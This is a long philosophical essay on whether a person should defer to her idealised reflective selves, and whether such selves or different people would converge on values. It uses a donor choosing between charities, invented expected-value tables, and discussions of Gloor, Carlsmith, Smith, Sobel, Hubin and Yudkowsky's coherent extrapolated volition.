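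A person has a practical reason to start from her present values, because her present self is making the choice and can't yet see things as a later self would. But she doesn't have to protect her present opinions. The donor wants her gift to do good much more than she wants to keep believing that nobody loses anything by never existing, so replacing that belief with a better one would be a gain by her present values.

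### Protecting some values and not others

People don't have to use the same procedure for all their values. In a note to *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor imagines someone who is quite sure she wants to live for others, but less sure she could set up a procedure reliable enough to decide between altruism and self-interest. On population ethics, she would rather keep learning with an open mind than commit to a theory now. On each question, she compares her trust in her own view with her trust in the procedure.

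She might therefore fix her altruism and leave population ethics open, as the donor does with her rule about caring for other people. But if she comes to believe that future people's lives matter as much as present ones, "living for others" may then mean spending nearly all her money on people who don't exist yet. She could prevent this by fixing a more detailed commitment, such as always giving half her money to people now alive, but that would also fix part of her answer to population ethics.

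Fixing convictions is risky for an overconfident person, who will probably fix too many and make them too specific. Suppose someone is certain that animals don't feel pain. If she protects only her wish to relieve suffering, evidence that animals do feel pain may still show her that she has been ignoring most suffering. If she protects her wish to relieve *human* suffering above everything else, the same evidence may change what she believes about animals without changing what she does for them. A broad commitment leaves her more room to correct herself, but it also leaves more room for a bad procedure to twist its meaning.

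Another method is to approve each step before taking it. Gloor suggests that before a person enhances her reasoning or her capacity for experience, she should ask whether she would still trust the judgement of the version of herself she is about to create. But stopping partway does not always restore what she had before. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that people can leave a job or drop out of college, but the experience will still have affected them.

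Small errors can also add up. If a procedure has twenty steps, each with an independent 5% chance of introducing a mistake that the next version of the person won't notice, the chance of avoiding all such mistakes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. She could reduce this risk by keeping an unchanged copy of her original self with the power to stop the process, but this would also make it harder to correct her original mistakes. For example, the person who is certain that animals don't feel pain might refuse to let her copy spend a month on a farm because she expects this to make the copy sentimental, even if it would have shown her that she was wrong.

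She can also treat her idealised selves as advisers, as Carlsmith recommends. If copies of her read dangerous novels and report back, she can learn about some transforming experiences without having them, and use or ignore what she learns. A report might still be manipulative, but she could ask for the reasons behind a recommendation and compare several reports before acting on any.

Another weakness of advice is that an overconfident person may not listen to it. The foundation leader was 99% sure that the hens didn't matter. If arguments with 90% reliability favoured the hens, her credence that they mattered would rise from 1% to about 8.3%. She would change her grant at any credence above about 2.6%, so the arguments were worth studying. If she had been 99.9% sure, the same arguments would have raised her credence from 0.1% to only about 0.9%. She would have kept her original grant, so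 she would have had no reason to pay for the arguments.

If the evidence supports her extra confidence, she is right to save the money. But if she is overconfident, she will turn down information that would have been worth $2.3 million to someone only slightly less sure, and her calculation will still look sound to her. MacAskill and his co-authors accept that people often change their moral views too readily when they hear a new argument, but they also think that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo make people resist changes they ought to make. Overconfidence can therefore lead someone to reflect too little, or to accept the wrong conclusion when she does reflect.

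The donor has no simulated copies to consult, but she can use a modest version of this method. She could talk to people who once shared her view of population ethics and gave it up, and ask them for reasons that don't presuppose their new view. Beforehand, she could write down what sort of reason would lead her to move some of her money to the charity that reduces extinction risk. She could still reject their advice, but with a written standard she would find it harder to demand more proof after hearing an argument she didn't like.

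## What convergence adds to the case

Suppose the donor talks to ten people who once shared her view of population ethics but gave it up, and all ten now favour the charity that lowers extinction risk. She then imagines several ways of spending her ten years of reflection, and judges that each would probably lead her to the same conclusion. Both results seem to count in favour of deferring. But agreement among other people would give her a different kind of support from agreement among her own idealised selves, and neither would settle whether she had to defer.

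### Agreement across runs, procedures and people

If runs of one procedure converged, so that the donor reached the same view whatever order she read the library's books in, there would be a fact about where that procedure led, and she could be right or wrong about it now. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor says reflection would then work much as it does for a moral realist, except that each person would be discovering their own values. If the runs led her to different views, he would suspect that something about the way she reflects was unreliable. Agreement across runs doesn't show that a procedure is good, though, since the bliss machine might convert her every time.

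Convergence across procedures would make the donor's answer depend less on accident. She can't justify ten rounds of checking over eleven, but she wouldn't need to if both led to the same view. Carlsmith points out that people can answer almost any worry about indeterminacy this way, by hoping that extra copies, time and checks eventually stop changing the conclusion. The donor would still have to say which procedures count. She will want to leave out brainwashing, which could produce any view. But if she leaves out every procedure whose result she dislikes, the agreement among the rest reflects only how she chose them.

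Convergence across people might be evidence of a shared truth. Gloor thinks a shared moral truth could only consist in such agreement, and he calls the view that such a truth exists "naturalist" moral realism. Realism defined this way predicts agreement, and that prediction could turn out false. Realists who think moral facts are independent of everyone's opinions can treat agreement only as evidence, and it has other possible explanations. A reader of Carlsmith's essay compared ethics to telling the time. Cave dwellers might have argued over whether to trust the sun, their hunger or the behaviour of animals, whereas people now mostly agree, partly because good clocks all track the same thing. But people can also agree because they share a weakness, and the same persuasive book may have converted all ten of the donor's advisers. She would learn more from the agreement of ten people who had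 started with different views and never met.

Agreement between people is also useful when they have to act together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article about what an extremely advanced AI should aim at, describes two hypothetical scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept the other's figure or a compromise, but both trust experiments to settle the matter. If the donor and her brother ran a foundation together, they could similarly agree now to fund whatever both would favour after reflection, though they might still favour different things.

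Gloor considers the worry that people with different moral convictions will fight. He thinks realism is the more dangerous view, because someone who believes there is a single right answer may feel entitled to use unfair tactics against those who reject it. An anti-realist can care deeply about her own view and still compromise, much as supporters of rival parties accept the result of an election. On this view, the brother and sister would have to divide the money, but they wouldn't have to regard each other as mistaken.

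### Betting on convergence

In 2021, Gloor described an argument that deferring to reflection is the rational choice for anyone who is uncertain about metaethics. If different reflection procedures converge, people who trust their present convictions too much will miss the answer. If the procedures don't converge, all their outcomes have equal standing, so it doesn't matter which one a person reaches. Deferring might therefore help and can't hurt. Gloor accepts this argument for people whose values are still under-defined, but not for people with firm convictions.

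A table with invented numbers shows where the two groups differ. It assigns 10 to acting on values a person would endorse if she knew where the procedures led, and 2 to acting on any others. She is assumed to endorse the procedures' result if they converge, but if they don't, deferring gives her whichever view her own procedure happened to produce.

| Person and choice | Procedures converge on another view | Procedures converge on her present view | Procedures don't converge |
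|---|---|---|---|
| No conviction, follows her leaning | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| No conviction, defers | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Conviction, keeps it | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Conviction, defers | 10 | 10 | 2 |

A person without a conviction never does worse by deferring. She gains 8 if the procedures converge on a view other than the one she leans towards, and otherwise does equally well whether or not she defers. The donor is in this position on population ethics.

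With a conviction, she has something to lose in the last column. Let *d* be the chance that the procedures converge on a different view, *s* the chance that they converge on the view she already holds, and *n* the chance that they don't converge. These add up to 1. The expected values are:

- Keeping the conviction: 2*d* + 10*s* + 10*n*
- Deferring: 10*d* + 10*s* + 2*n*

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 8*d* − 8*n*. So deferring is better only if *d* is greater than *n*, that is, only if convergence on a different view is more likely than no convergence.

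If the procedures could never converge on her present view, *s* would be zero and *n* would equal 1 − *d*. She should then defer only if convergence on a different view was more likely than not. Now let *c* be the chance of convergence, and suppose that convergence would be equally likely to support her present view or a different one. Then *d* is *c*/2 and *n* is 1 − *c*, so deferring is better only if *c*/2 > 1 − *c*, or *c* > 2/3. At a 60% chance of convergence, keeping the conviction is worth 7.6 and deferring is worth 6.8. If she thought that convergence had a 90% chance of supporting her present view, the threshold would rise to about 91%.

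The table covers only the bet on convergence, not the errors that reflection might correct even if its results varied. Correcting those errors can be reason enough to reflect. The bet also requires less agreement than a shared moral truth would. If every procedure led the donor to one view and her brother to the opposite view, each would still score 10 by deferring.

Carlsmith once had a related reason for deferring, which needed no estimate of how likely convergence was. He treated idealising subjectivism as an interim view that would do tolerably well under each of three metaethical theories:

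- Value is independent of people's attitudes, but their idealised attitudes always converge on it. Someone who defers will then find it.
- Value is independent of people's attitudes, and their idealised attitudes sometimes miss it. Someone who defers may go wrong, but reflection was her best shot anyway.
- A person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable relative to her. Deferring is then correct.

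He has become less comfortable with this reasoning. Similar arguments would support using either kind of realism as the interim view, since in each case people would go on reflecting in the only way they know. He also finds that metaethical questions affect other moral questions in so many places that it seems important to decide which theory is most likely true. And he doubts that "do your idealisation procedure" is a clear enough instruction to take for granted. If the donor's procedures give different results, the instruction doesn't specify which to use.

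If idealised attitudes can miss independent value, the donor's present view might be correct, and more reflection might lead her away from it. To call reflection her best shot, she needs some reason to think that it usually brings people closer to the truth.

### Whether a shared answer is worth more

The table gives a lone conviction the same 10 as a view on which every procedure converges. Someone who hopes for a shared moral truth might think finding it would be worth much more. Suppose she gives 30 to acting on a view that all careful thinkers would reach. By deferring, she would gain 28 if they converged on a view other than hers and lose 8 if they didn't converge. Assuming they could not converge on her present view, she should defer if the chance of convergence is above 8/36, or about 22%. If she replaced 30 with a large enough number, she should give up almost any conviction for even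 a small chance of convergence.

Gloor rejects the larger number. He says naturalist realism and his own anti-realism have "commensurate currencies", meaning that a conviction is worth the same to the person who holds it under either view. By his definition, whether the conviction is the moral truth or one of several defensible moralities depends only on what other people would conclude. He meant his drowning-child example to show that this makes no difference to how much the person cares.

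This is persuasive for someone who, like the donor, mainly cares about the people she could help. But some people care about agreement itself. Gloor allows that reluctance to form convictions where experts disagree might be a deeply held principle, not just the result of a mistaken belief in realism. For someone with that principle, a conviction that other careful people reject might be worth only 5, which would give her a stronger reason to bet on convergence.

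Gloor compares moral views to mountains in a foggy landscape. A single unmistakable mountain would mean that naturalist realism was true, and several would mean that it was false, but in thick fog nobody can tell how many there are. The bet is risky only for someone who has already found the mountain she wants to climb. Someone who sees the mountains but doesn't want to climb any of them faces no bet, because her interest in morality is only academic.

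Fog is a reason to defer, and Gloor thinks the strength of that reason depends on how much fog there is and how far a person's motivation is already attached to something she can see. The donor can see her commitment to helping others clearly, but most of population ethics is still in fog. If reflection cleared the fog but left her values under-defined, she could still divide her gift among several views, as if they had seats in a parliament. But no fact would remain for her to be uncertain about, so the division would be, as Gloor notes, a way of coping with indecision.

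### Convictions that others don't share

In a dialogue Gloor wrote, a critic finds Gloor's position puzzling. If there are several defensible moralities, the critic can understand being indifferent between them, but not being strongly convinced of one while expecting equally careful people to reject it. To the critic, such arbitrariness seems to conflict with the very meaning of morality.

Gloor answers with his comparison between moral outlooks and kinds of athletic fitness. When people who badly want to be ideally fit learn that there is more than one ideal, some no longer care which one they pursue, while others still feel strongly drawn to one and train for it.

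He thinks moral convictions can develop in the same way. Someone reads Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child and concludes that it is better to spend money on reducing poverty than on a luxury watch. Because she now wants to help, she studies wellbeing and population ethics. She comes to think several theories are defensible, but one appeals to her deeply. Her motivation came from the child and from people in poverty. It never depended on a belief that every reasonable person would share it, so she doesn't lose it when she gives up that belief.

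However, an athlete's choice mostly affects the athlete, while the donor's choice will affect people who might go blind and people who might never exist. She is more like a coach who chooses a sport for a whole school. The pupils could fairly ask why her tastes should decide, and a deep love of sprinting would hardly be a good enough reason. Gloor's willingness to compromise with people who disagree partly answers this complaint, although future people can't negotiate with the donor.

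The critic might also treat disagreement as a sign of error. Gloor agrees that it would be one if realism were true, but says it needn't weaken a conviction if anti-realism is correct. He lists other people's different intuitions among the bad reasons for deferring. This goes a little too far, because other people can show the donor what she would come to think. Her ten advisers started from her own view. If eight of them gave it up after studying the subject and two kept it, she would have some reason to expect to give it up, whether or not there is a shared truth. In the table, that would raise *d*. People who had never found her view plausible would tell her less about how her own view would change.

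### When every procedure leads somewhere terrible

Carlsmith imagines a harmful idea that takes over every version of him as it approaches full information, whatever precautions it takes. All his idealisation procedures would then converge, but the result might still be wrong in some sense. He isn't sure that idealising subjectivists can explain how such an idea differs from the truth about value. He also notes that the example is in tension with the Humean view that a fully informed mind could value anything, because here full information always leads to the same values. An idea that powerful may not exist, but idealised selves that all developed from the donor could still share a weakness, and adding more of them wouldn't correct it.

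A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend was assuming that he would have to accept this self's authority. In Carlsmith's view, the friend could reject this self, and the parts of himself that had produced it, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. He has to decide how to respond to the fact that he would become like Voldemort under conditions he once considered ideal.

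Someone who favours deferring could reply that the friend might be refusing to learn. The slaveholder from earlier might have been just as horrified by an idealised self who wanted to free the people he owned. People may find it hard to tell horror at a moral improvement from horror at a corruption. The friend could ask his idealised self for reasons, but he might dismiss good ones or accept bad ones. Carlsmith's point is that people still have to decide for themselves whether to defer, even if their idealised selves converge. He doesn't claim that they will always reject the right selves.

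The table assumes the authority that Carlsmith denies, since it always gives 10 for deferring when the procedures converge. Suppose a convinced person thinks there is an 80% chance that the procedures will converge on a view different from hers, and a 20% chance that they won't converge. According to the table, deferring is worth 8.4 and keeping her conviction is worth 3.6. Now suppose that she would reject half of the views they might converge on, even after learning that every procedure led to them. In those cases she should get 10 for keeping her conviction and 2 for deferring. Deferring is then worth 5.2 and keeping her conviction is worth 6.8, although convergence is just as likely as before.

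Deferring can also be unsafe for someone without convictions. The table gives 2 for every view she wouldn't stand behind, but acting for a Voldemort could be far worse than acting on a weak leaning. She can defer without risk only if she can rule out such results or keeps the right to refuse them.

### Agreement on part of the answer

Full convergence may be more than a person needs. Carlsmith thinks few of his possible idealised selves would try to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. If none of the plausible ones would torture cats, then torturing cats would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagreed about much else. He might also prefer the world that any of them would create to the one he would create without further reflection. He could then reasonably defer to any of them without knowing which was the real standard, just as people can know that someone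 is bald without being able to say exactly who counts as bald.

Arbital applies the idea to whole populations. If they knew and understood more, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. An AI that served their idealised wishes should then stop people being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If people's idealised wishes seemed to agree on nothing, the article recommends suspecting the method used to work them out. That is sensible up to a point, but a person who kept changing the method until she found agreement would eventually find some. A note in the article warns that after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably have hidden flaws.

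When idealised selves disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their views. Carlsmith accepts that averaging, voting or picking one at random brings back the question of which procedure to use. But he thinks the selves could be unsure which voting rule was best and still unanimously reject a rule that made all of them lose horribly.

In one version of the moral parliament, a randomly chosen member takes complete control if negotiations fail. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this seemingly fair rule could let a cruel minority extort the rest. Arbital describes the danger for a population, but it would also arise among the donor's idealised selves. Suppose 1% of them want to create a hell for all the others, and that a hell would be a hundred times as bad as a good outcome would be good. If negotiations failed, the expected value for the others would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly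 worse than nothing. They would do better to give the cruel 1% all the donor's money in return for a promise to do no harm. None of the other 99% would then get what they wanted, even though they all wanted roughly the same thing.

Partial convergence would rule out many uses of the donor's money that never tempted her, such as buying bricks to eat, but her idealised selves may still disagree about the question that led her to consult them. They could still help if they recommended the same action for different reasons. Some might want to reduce extinction risk so that future generations can exist. Others might care only about people alive now, and support the same charity because extinction would kill them. The donor would then know where to send her money without settling population ethics.

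### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed some measures for deciding how far to rely on idealised wishes. He was writing about what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity, but the measures can also be applied to one person. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable or variable a person's idealised wishes are. If the donor would favour the blindness charity in half of her runs and the extinction charity in the other half, the spread is large.
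- *Muddle* is how far those wishes conflict with themselves. It would be high if she would regret giving to either charity and wish that she had chosen the other.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to her present self, and how far firm steps led to them.

At a short distance from her idealised self, a person would readily agree with its conclusion once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky notes that a person's wish to be better can reduce spread, the uncertainty about what she would want if idealised. Someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City, for example, might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But the same wish can add distance, because a person who keeps improving may become something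 her present self couldn't understand.

Convergence across runs means low spread among the results, but it doesn't measure their distance from the present self. If every version of Carlsmith became a galaxy Joe who wanted the same mirrored machines, there would be no spread, but the present Carlsmith would still have no idea what was good about them. The friend's Voldemort is a different problem, because Carlsmith can understand its wishes and rejects them.

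Yudkowsky would give idealised selves more power to forbid than to command. He imagines an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now grasp. That may not be a good reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop them destroying existing cheesecakes. A warning against a narrow set of outcomes leaves most of the future open, so he would act on it with less agreement among idealised selves, and with those selves further removed from present people, than he would require for a positive instruction. Later in the same essay he stopped treating this rule as essential to the starting design, because he feared it could make people's first attempt at the procedure too hard to replace.

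The rule is most useful when someone has many options. Galaxy Joe warned Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. If the puppies and the mirrored machines were the only options, heeding the warning would mean building the machines. If Carlsmith could also do nothing, he could take the warning seriously without trusting the instruction. A warning against one of the donor's two charities likewise amounts to a recommendation of the other, unless she can keep the money for now or find a third use for it.

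Even low spread and short distance wouldn't help the donor if her idealised selves never made up their own minds. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that a single unifying moral theory was waiting to be found, and concluded that people would have to reach an answer by making the decision. They can't get that answer from their idealised selves if all those selves can do is ask an idealised self in turn. At least some of the donor's idealised selves have to judge for themselves before they can agree on anything.

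Whether people's values agree may depend on how far they are extrapolated. The forum post *CEV* observes that a Christian fundamentalist, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours much the same way, but would use complete power over the universe very differently. It concludes that the further people's values are extrapolated, the harder it is to make them cohere.

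## Whether idealised selves would agree

The donor wants to know whether her own idealised selves would agree about population ethics. Much of the philosophical debate has been about a harder question, whether all fully rational beings would come to want the same things, however different they were at the start. An argument against that sort of agreement may not apply to her, because all her idealised selves develop from the same person. Her brother is an intermediate case, because he is a different person but is also human and grew up in the same family.

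### Smith's case for agreement between people

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that there are normative reasons, considerations that justify acting in a certain way, only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. He also thought we could have some confidence that they would. Sobel argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) that Smith doesn't adequately support either claim.

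Smith's fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. To deliberate correctly, the agent must, among other things, imagine its options properly and try to fit its desires into a coherent and justified whole. Correct deliberation can't require the agent to end up caring about other people, because Smith would then get agreement only by refusing to call people who don't care about others rational.

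Sobel shows that it's hard to say what these agents would have to agree about. Suppose the donor and her brother both want her to have the larger slice of a cake. They want the same outcome, but they don't converge in Smith's sense, which requires each of them to want the same thing from their own point of view. If all rational agents wanted only their own pleasure, they would converge in this sense but might still fight over the cake. So even if Smith was right, the donor and her brother might not agree on how to spend a joint fund.

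The agreement also has to be fairly specific. Perhaps every rational agent wants to live a good life, but we could infer almost nothing from that about what any of them would do. Sobel worries that a defender of convergence could answer each apparent disagreement by describing people's desires more vaguely until the descriptions matched.

Tastes seem an obvious obstacle to agreement, since nobody expects full information to make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith handles this by counting a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the bar that sells good wine. So rational agents could have different tastes and still agree about what to do given each set of tastes.

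This doesn't work for ideals. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be happy to eat it if he came to like it. He is also against cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. The donor's concern for others is an ideal of this sort, which is why she wants to rule out any procedure that would remove it. Sobel concludes that Smith's agents would have to agree about which of their preferences were tastes and which were ideals, and also share all their ideals, including personal ones that have little to do with morality. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look, while others regard this as a matter of taste.

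Smith thought reasons required convergence because otherwise they would depend on whatever desires a person happened to have, which he considered arbitrary. Sobel replies that people act on such desires all the time without confusion. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and that preference is enough to give him a reason to choose it. On Smith's view, if rational agents failed to converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain. Sobel can't take this implication seriously, and its implausibility does seem a good ground for thinking that the donor's reasons don't depend on everyone else's.

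### Beings who might never agree

Correcting people's beliefs would remove some disagreements. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, describes two people who support different welfare policies because they disagree about the policies' effects. Once both know the effects, they may want the same policy. New information can even change what someone wants for its own sake. Hubin imagines discovering that his love of dangerous sports frightens his family, and losing the desire because he cares more about not frightening them.

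Making their values more coherent can also help people agree. Suppose two people each want their friends to flourish but have no such wish for strangers. If neither can find a difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, both may come to want everyone to flourish.

But Hubin also imagines one person who wants others to flourish and another who wants them to suffer and die, each for its own sake. He sees no reason to think that more facts and more coherence would make these two agree. Maybe nobody is like the second person, or maybe anyone like that also has other desires that an argument could appeal to. Hubin says agreement would then be due to a lucky fact about human nature, and correct deliberation would not have guaranteed it.

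Smith can't rely on this kind of luck. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he explains that his theory required agreement among all possible beings with ideally rational desires, including beings that will never exist. If every actual person happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be accidental, and beings elsewhere who wanted something different would be subject to a different morality. The donor can accept lucky agreement because she isn't trying to prove that morality binds every possible mind. It doesn't matter to her whether her idealised selves agree because they are rational or because they are human.

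The philosopher Sharon Street argues that there could be "ideally coherent eccentrics", who value very strange things without making any mistake. One of her examples, taken from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although he minds the agony as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes Street's two readings of the case and argues for a third. On one of Street's readings, the man's preferences change at midnight, so he regrets scheduling a painful operation for Tuesday. Street points out that his earlier and later selves would in effect be at war.

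Carlsmith's agent who wants to eat as many bricks as possible may be a more convincing example of coherence than a man in conflict with himself, because the agent's preference need never waver. Someone could still object that goals, like scientific theories, should be simple, and that it is irrational to treat Tuesdays or bricks as special for no reason.

Hubin gives a more everyday example that makes this objection look weaker. He imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. His desires would be simpler if he wanted all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake he makes by leaving them as they are. If he makes no mistake, a demand for simplicity won't lead eccentrics to want what everyone else wants.

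A single exception would also break agreement among all rational agents. Gilbert Harman's example was a successful criminal who might be fully rational and still see no reason to stop. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's answer to Harman was inadequate, and that Smith's demand for unanimity is much stronger than it first appears.

Smith now calls his 1994 attempt to establish convergence a failure. He illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names are a joke about Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both work hard to bring their principles and judgements into balance, consider each other's premises carefully, and find what seem to them good grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on a kind of agreement between people.

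To show that ideal reasoners converge, Smith would have to say which of two disagreeing reasoners had started from bad premises. He can't define good premises as the ones that lead to the moral truth, because convergence was supposed to establish that there is a moral truth. In 1994 he blamed lasting disagreement on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he never showed how to identify either without assuming what ideal reasoners would conclude.

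Smith still believes in a morality that binds everyone, and he now tries to derive it from what it is to be an agent. He thinks agents can be judged by a standard that belongs to their kind, just as parasites can be judged as parasites by how well they live off their hosts. He argues that this standard gives all reflective agents the same moral obligations. If the argument works, Shinger and Shcanlon can appeal to something besides their own premises. They might still ask why they should care about meeting this standard, particularly if it meant giving up conclusions they had reached after a lifetime of thought.

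### What the history of moral agreement shows

Smith's main evidence was historical. People once disagreed bitterly about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, and moral argument helped to settle some of these disputes. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. Michael Huemer has more recently made a similar argument, as Hassan (2019) notes in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. Huemer points to a trend towards liberal values that has lasted for thousands of years and reached almost every country.

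Sobel doubts that reasoning explains so much of the agreement. He says many of the arguments that produced it were factually or logically flawed. Their audiences were often in no position to object, or already shared most of the speaker's moral vocabulary and education. Some speakers were persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. History would support Smith only if it included a series of cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of facts and good arguments.

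Hassan adds that people may agree because they are afraid to stand out. In an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, people sat in a dark room and watched a spot of light that seemed to move. They saw very different movements at first, but their judgements tended to converge when they had to describe what they saw to the rest of a group. Hassan thinks a similar fear might be even stronger in moral debates, because people care so much about their moral reputation.

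An example with invented numbers shows how much the cause of agreement matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that fully rational people would converge. She thinks the chance of seeing as much historical agreement as we do is 90% if they would and 60% if they wouldn't, because force, fashion and shared schooling also produce agreement. The history should then raise her confidence only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If she instead found isolated cultures that had reached the same view by good arguments, and thought this five times as likely if rational people would converge as if they wouldn't, her confidence should rise from 50% to about 83%.

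If the donor's copies discussed their conclusions, they could influence one another as the subjects in Sherif's dark room did, so she would learn more by keeping them apart until the end.

Present disagreement among people is also weak evidence that their idealised selves would disagree, because no one has come close to meeting Smith's conditions. Parfit wrote in 1984 that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, so we couldn't yet predict whether everyone would come to agree, as people do in mathematics. Sobel points out that this hope doesn't fit well with Smith's appeal to history. Much past moral agreement relied on religious authority, so if non-religious ethics has only just begun, the older agreement is weak evidence of where it will lead.

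Even the instability of people's moral judgements from one week to the next is hard to interpret. Someone might give different answers because her attention wanders. Her idealised selves could correct for this by considering the question many times, and they might all reach the same view. But if her answers differ because nothing about her favours either one, repeating the question would only show that she is split. A week-long experiment can't easily distinguish these explanations.

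### How one person could reach different answers

The donor's idealised selves all begin with her desires, her memories and her way of thinking, so their starting points don't differ as a benevolent person's and a malevolent person's do. But Hubin argues that this may not be enough to make them agree. He calls one set of desires an *admissible successor* to another if a person could get from the earlier set to the later one without any rational error, using only true information and correct deliberation. His underdetermination thesis is that at least one set of desires has at least two admissible successors. He thinks this is almost certainly true on Smith's account of deliberation.

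His reason is that people can often make the same desires coherent in more than one way, just as different rules can fit the same numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one each time. A scientist could wait for the next number to see which rule holds, but someone organising her values has no independent source of correct answers, so she may be left with two equally good systems.

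The thesis is only that this happens for some possible set of desires, so it doesn't prove that the donor's values are under-defined or that her idealised selves would disagree. A person who strongly dislikes exceptions might choose the simpler system on every run, even though another system was equally rational. Her runs would then converge because of her temperament. Hubin would count this as an arbitrary feature of her psychology, but it is still part of who she is, and she may be content for her choice to depend on it.

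The order in which a person encounters the same material can affect which system she ends up with. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* suggests a simple mechanism for this path-dependence, in which she becomes more attached to her principles each time she brings all her current beliefs into balance. Whatever she reads next then has to compete with principles she now holds more strongly.

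Suppose the donor begins her ten years with two judgements about particular cases:

- A couple who choose not to have children have not made the world worse.
- It would be bad if humanity died out because everyone made that choice.

One author in her library argues for Neutrality, the principle that adding happy people doesn't make the world better. Another argues for Addition, the principle that it does. Neutrality explains her judgement about the couple but not her judgement about extinction, and Addition does the reverse. Suppose each principle gets 3 points for its general arguments, and 3 more if it explains a judgement she still holds.

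If she reads the author who defends Neutrality first, it gets 6 points and she adopts it. She then reconsiders her judgement about extinction, which doesn't fit Neutrality, and decides that extinction would be bad only for the last generation, who would grow old with nobody to look after them. When she later reads about Addition, she no longer holds the judgement that supported it, so it gets only 3 points and she rejects it.

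If she reads the books in the other order, she adopts Addition with 6 points. She then decides that the childless couple made the world slightly worse than it could have been, though they had every right to, and Neutrality gets only 3 points. Both versions of the donor have read the same books and neither has made an obvious mistake, but they give to different charities.

A strong enough argument would win in either order. If the general arguments for Addition were worth 7 points, Addition would beat Neutrality by 7 to 6 when the donor met it last and by 10 to 3 when she met it first. In this example, order decides the outcome only when the general arguments are fairly evenly matched. But the advantage of going first could grow with time. If the donor spent five years applying Neutrality to other cases before she opened the second book, she might collect dozens of judgements that fitted it,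 and even the stronger argument for Addition would then fail. Giving her longer to reflect could therefore make her idealised selves disagree more.

She could remove the effect of reading order by writing down her original judgements and restoring them all before she compared the principles. The score would then be 6 to 6 whichever book she read first. But her selves would agree only that they were undecided, and they might split again if they had to choose.

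Something like this seems to happen among actual people. Gloor observes that views about ethics among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, cluster geographically and reflect what people read first. But these are different people, and they chose where to live and what to read. Someone already drawn to a view may have moved to a city where it was popular. The pattern gives the donor a reason to suspect that her own view might depend on the order of her reading, but she can't learn from it how much.

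Choices between conflicting motives may work in a similar way. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, Gloor describes deciding between a weekend of skiing and a weekend at home. He usually knows roughly how pleasant each would be. The choice is hard because he wants both to be comfortable and to lead an active life, and he tends to reframe the options until one seems clearly right. He thinks people form their most important goals by the same sort of process. If so, two versions of the donor could settle on different theories because they happened to frame the choice differently.

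Small differences can also grow. Hubin imagines two people who disagree slightly about how progressive income tax should be. As they learn more and make their views more coherent, one comes to want a radically egalitarian society and the other a meritocracy. Even on matters of fact, people who see the same evidence can come to disagree more if they trust different sources. Two copies of the donor would start out agreeing more than Hubin's two people, but after a few decades in different simulated lives, they might disagree almost as much as she and her brother do now.

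### Population ethics as a test case

Gloor expects careful people to go on disagreeing about population ethics, and most of his reasons concern disagreement between different people. In the essay on moral uncertainty and moral realism, he compares moral philosophy with mathematics and chemistry, which have rigorous and widely accepted methods for deciding what counts as knowledge. Moral philosophers have no such methods, and they don't agree on the basic building blocks of their subject. Even within the utilitarian tradition, where moral reasoning most resembles science, people who agree on much else have long disagreed about what wellbeing is and how to value new lives.

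A realist could say that every science was vague at first. Someone who sees a big grey animal behind the bushes may not know whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino, but can be sure it is one of them. Perhaps we can see the outline of morality in the same way. Gloor replies that if a cave dweller who counted mammoths had the thought "counting and things related to it", the thought would not determine whether it included fractions, imaginary numbers or geometry. He thinks "doing good for others" is similarly vague, and that morality may be nothing more than a blurred outline.

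This example also gives some reason to hope that idealised selves would agree. The cave dweller's thought didn't settle what mathematics would include, yet mathematicians now agree about a great deal, partly because they let different systems exist side by side. A mathematician can use two different geometries without having to say which is really geometry. The donor could study two theories of population ethics in the same way, but she would still have to decide which charity to give each dollar to.

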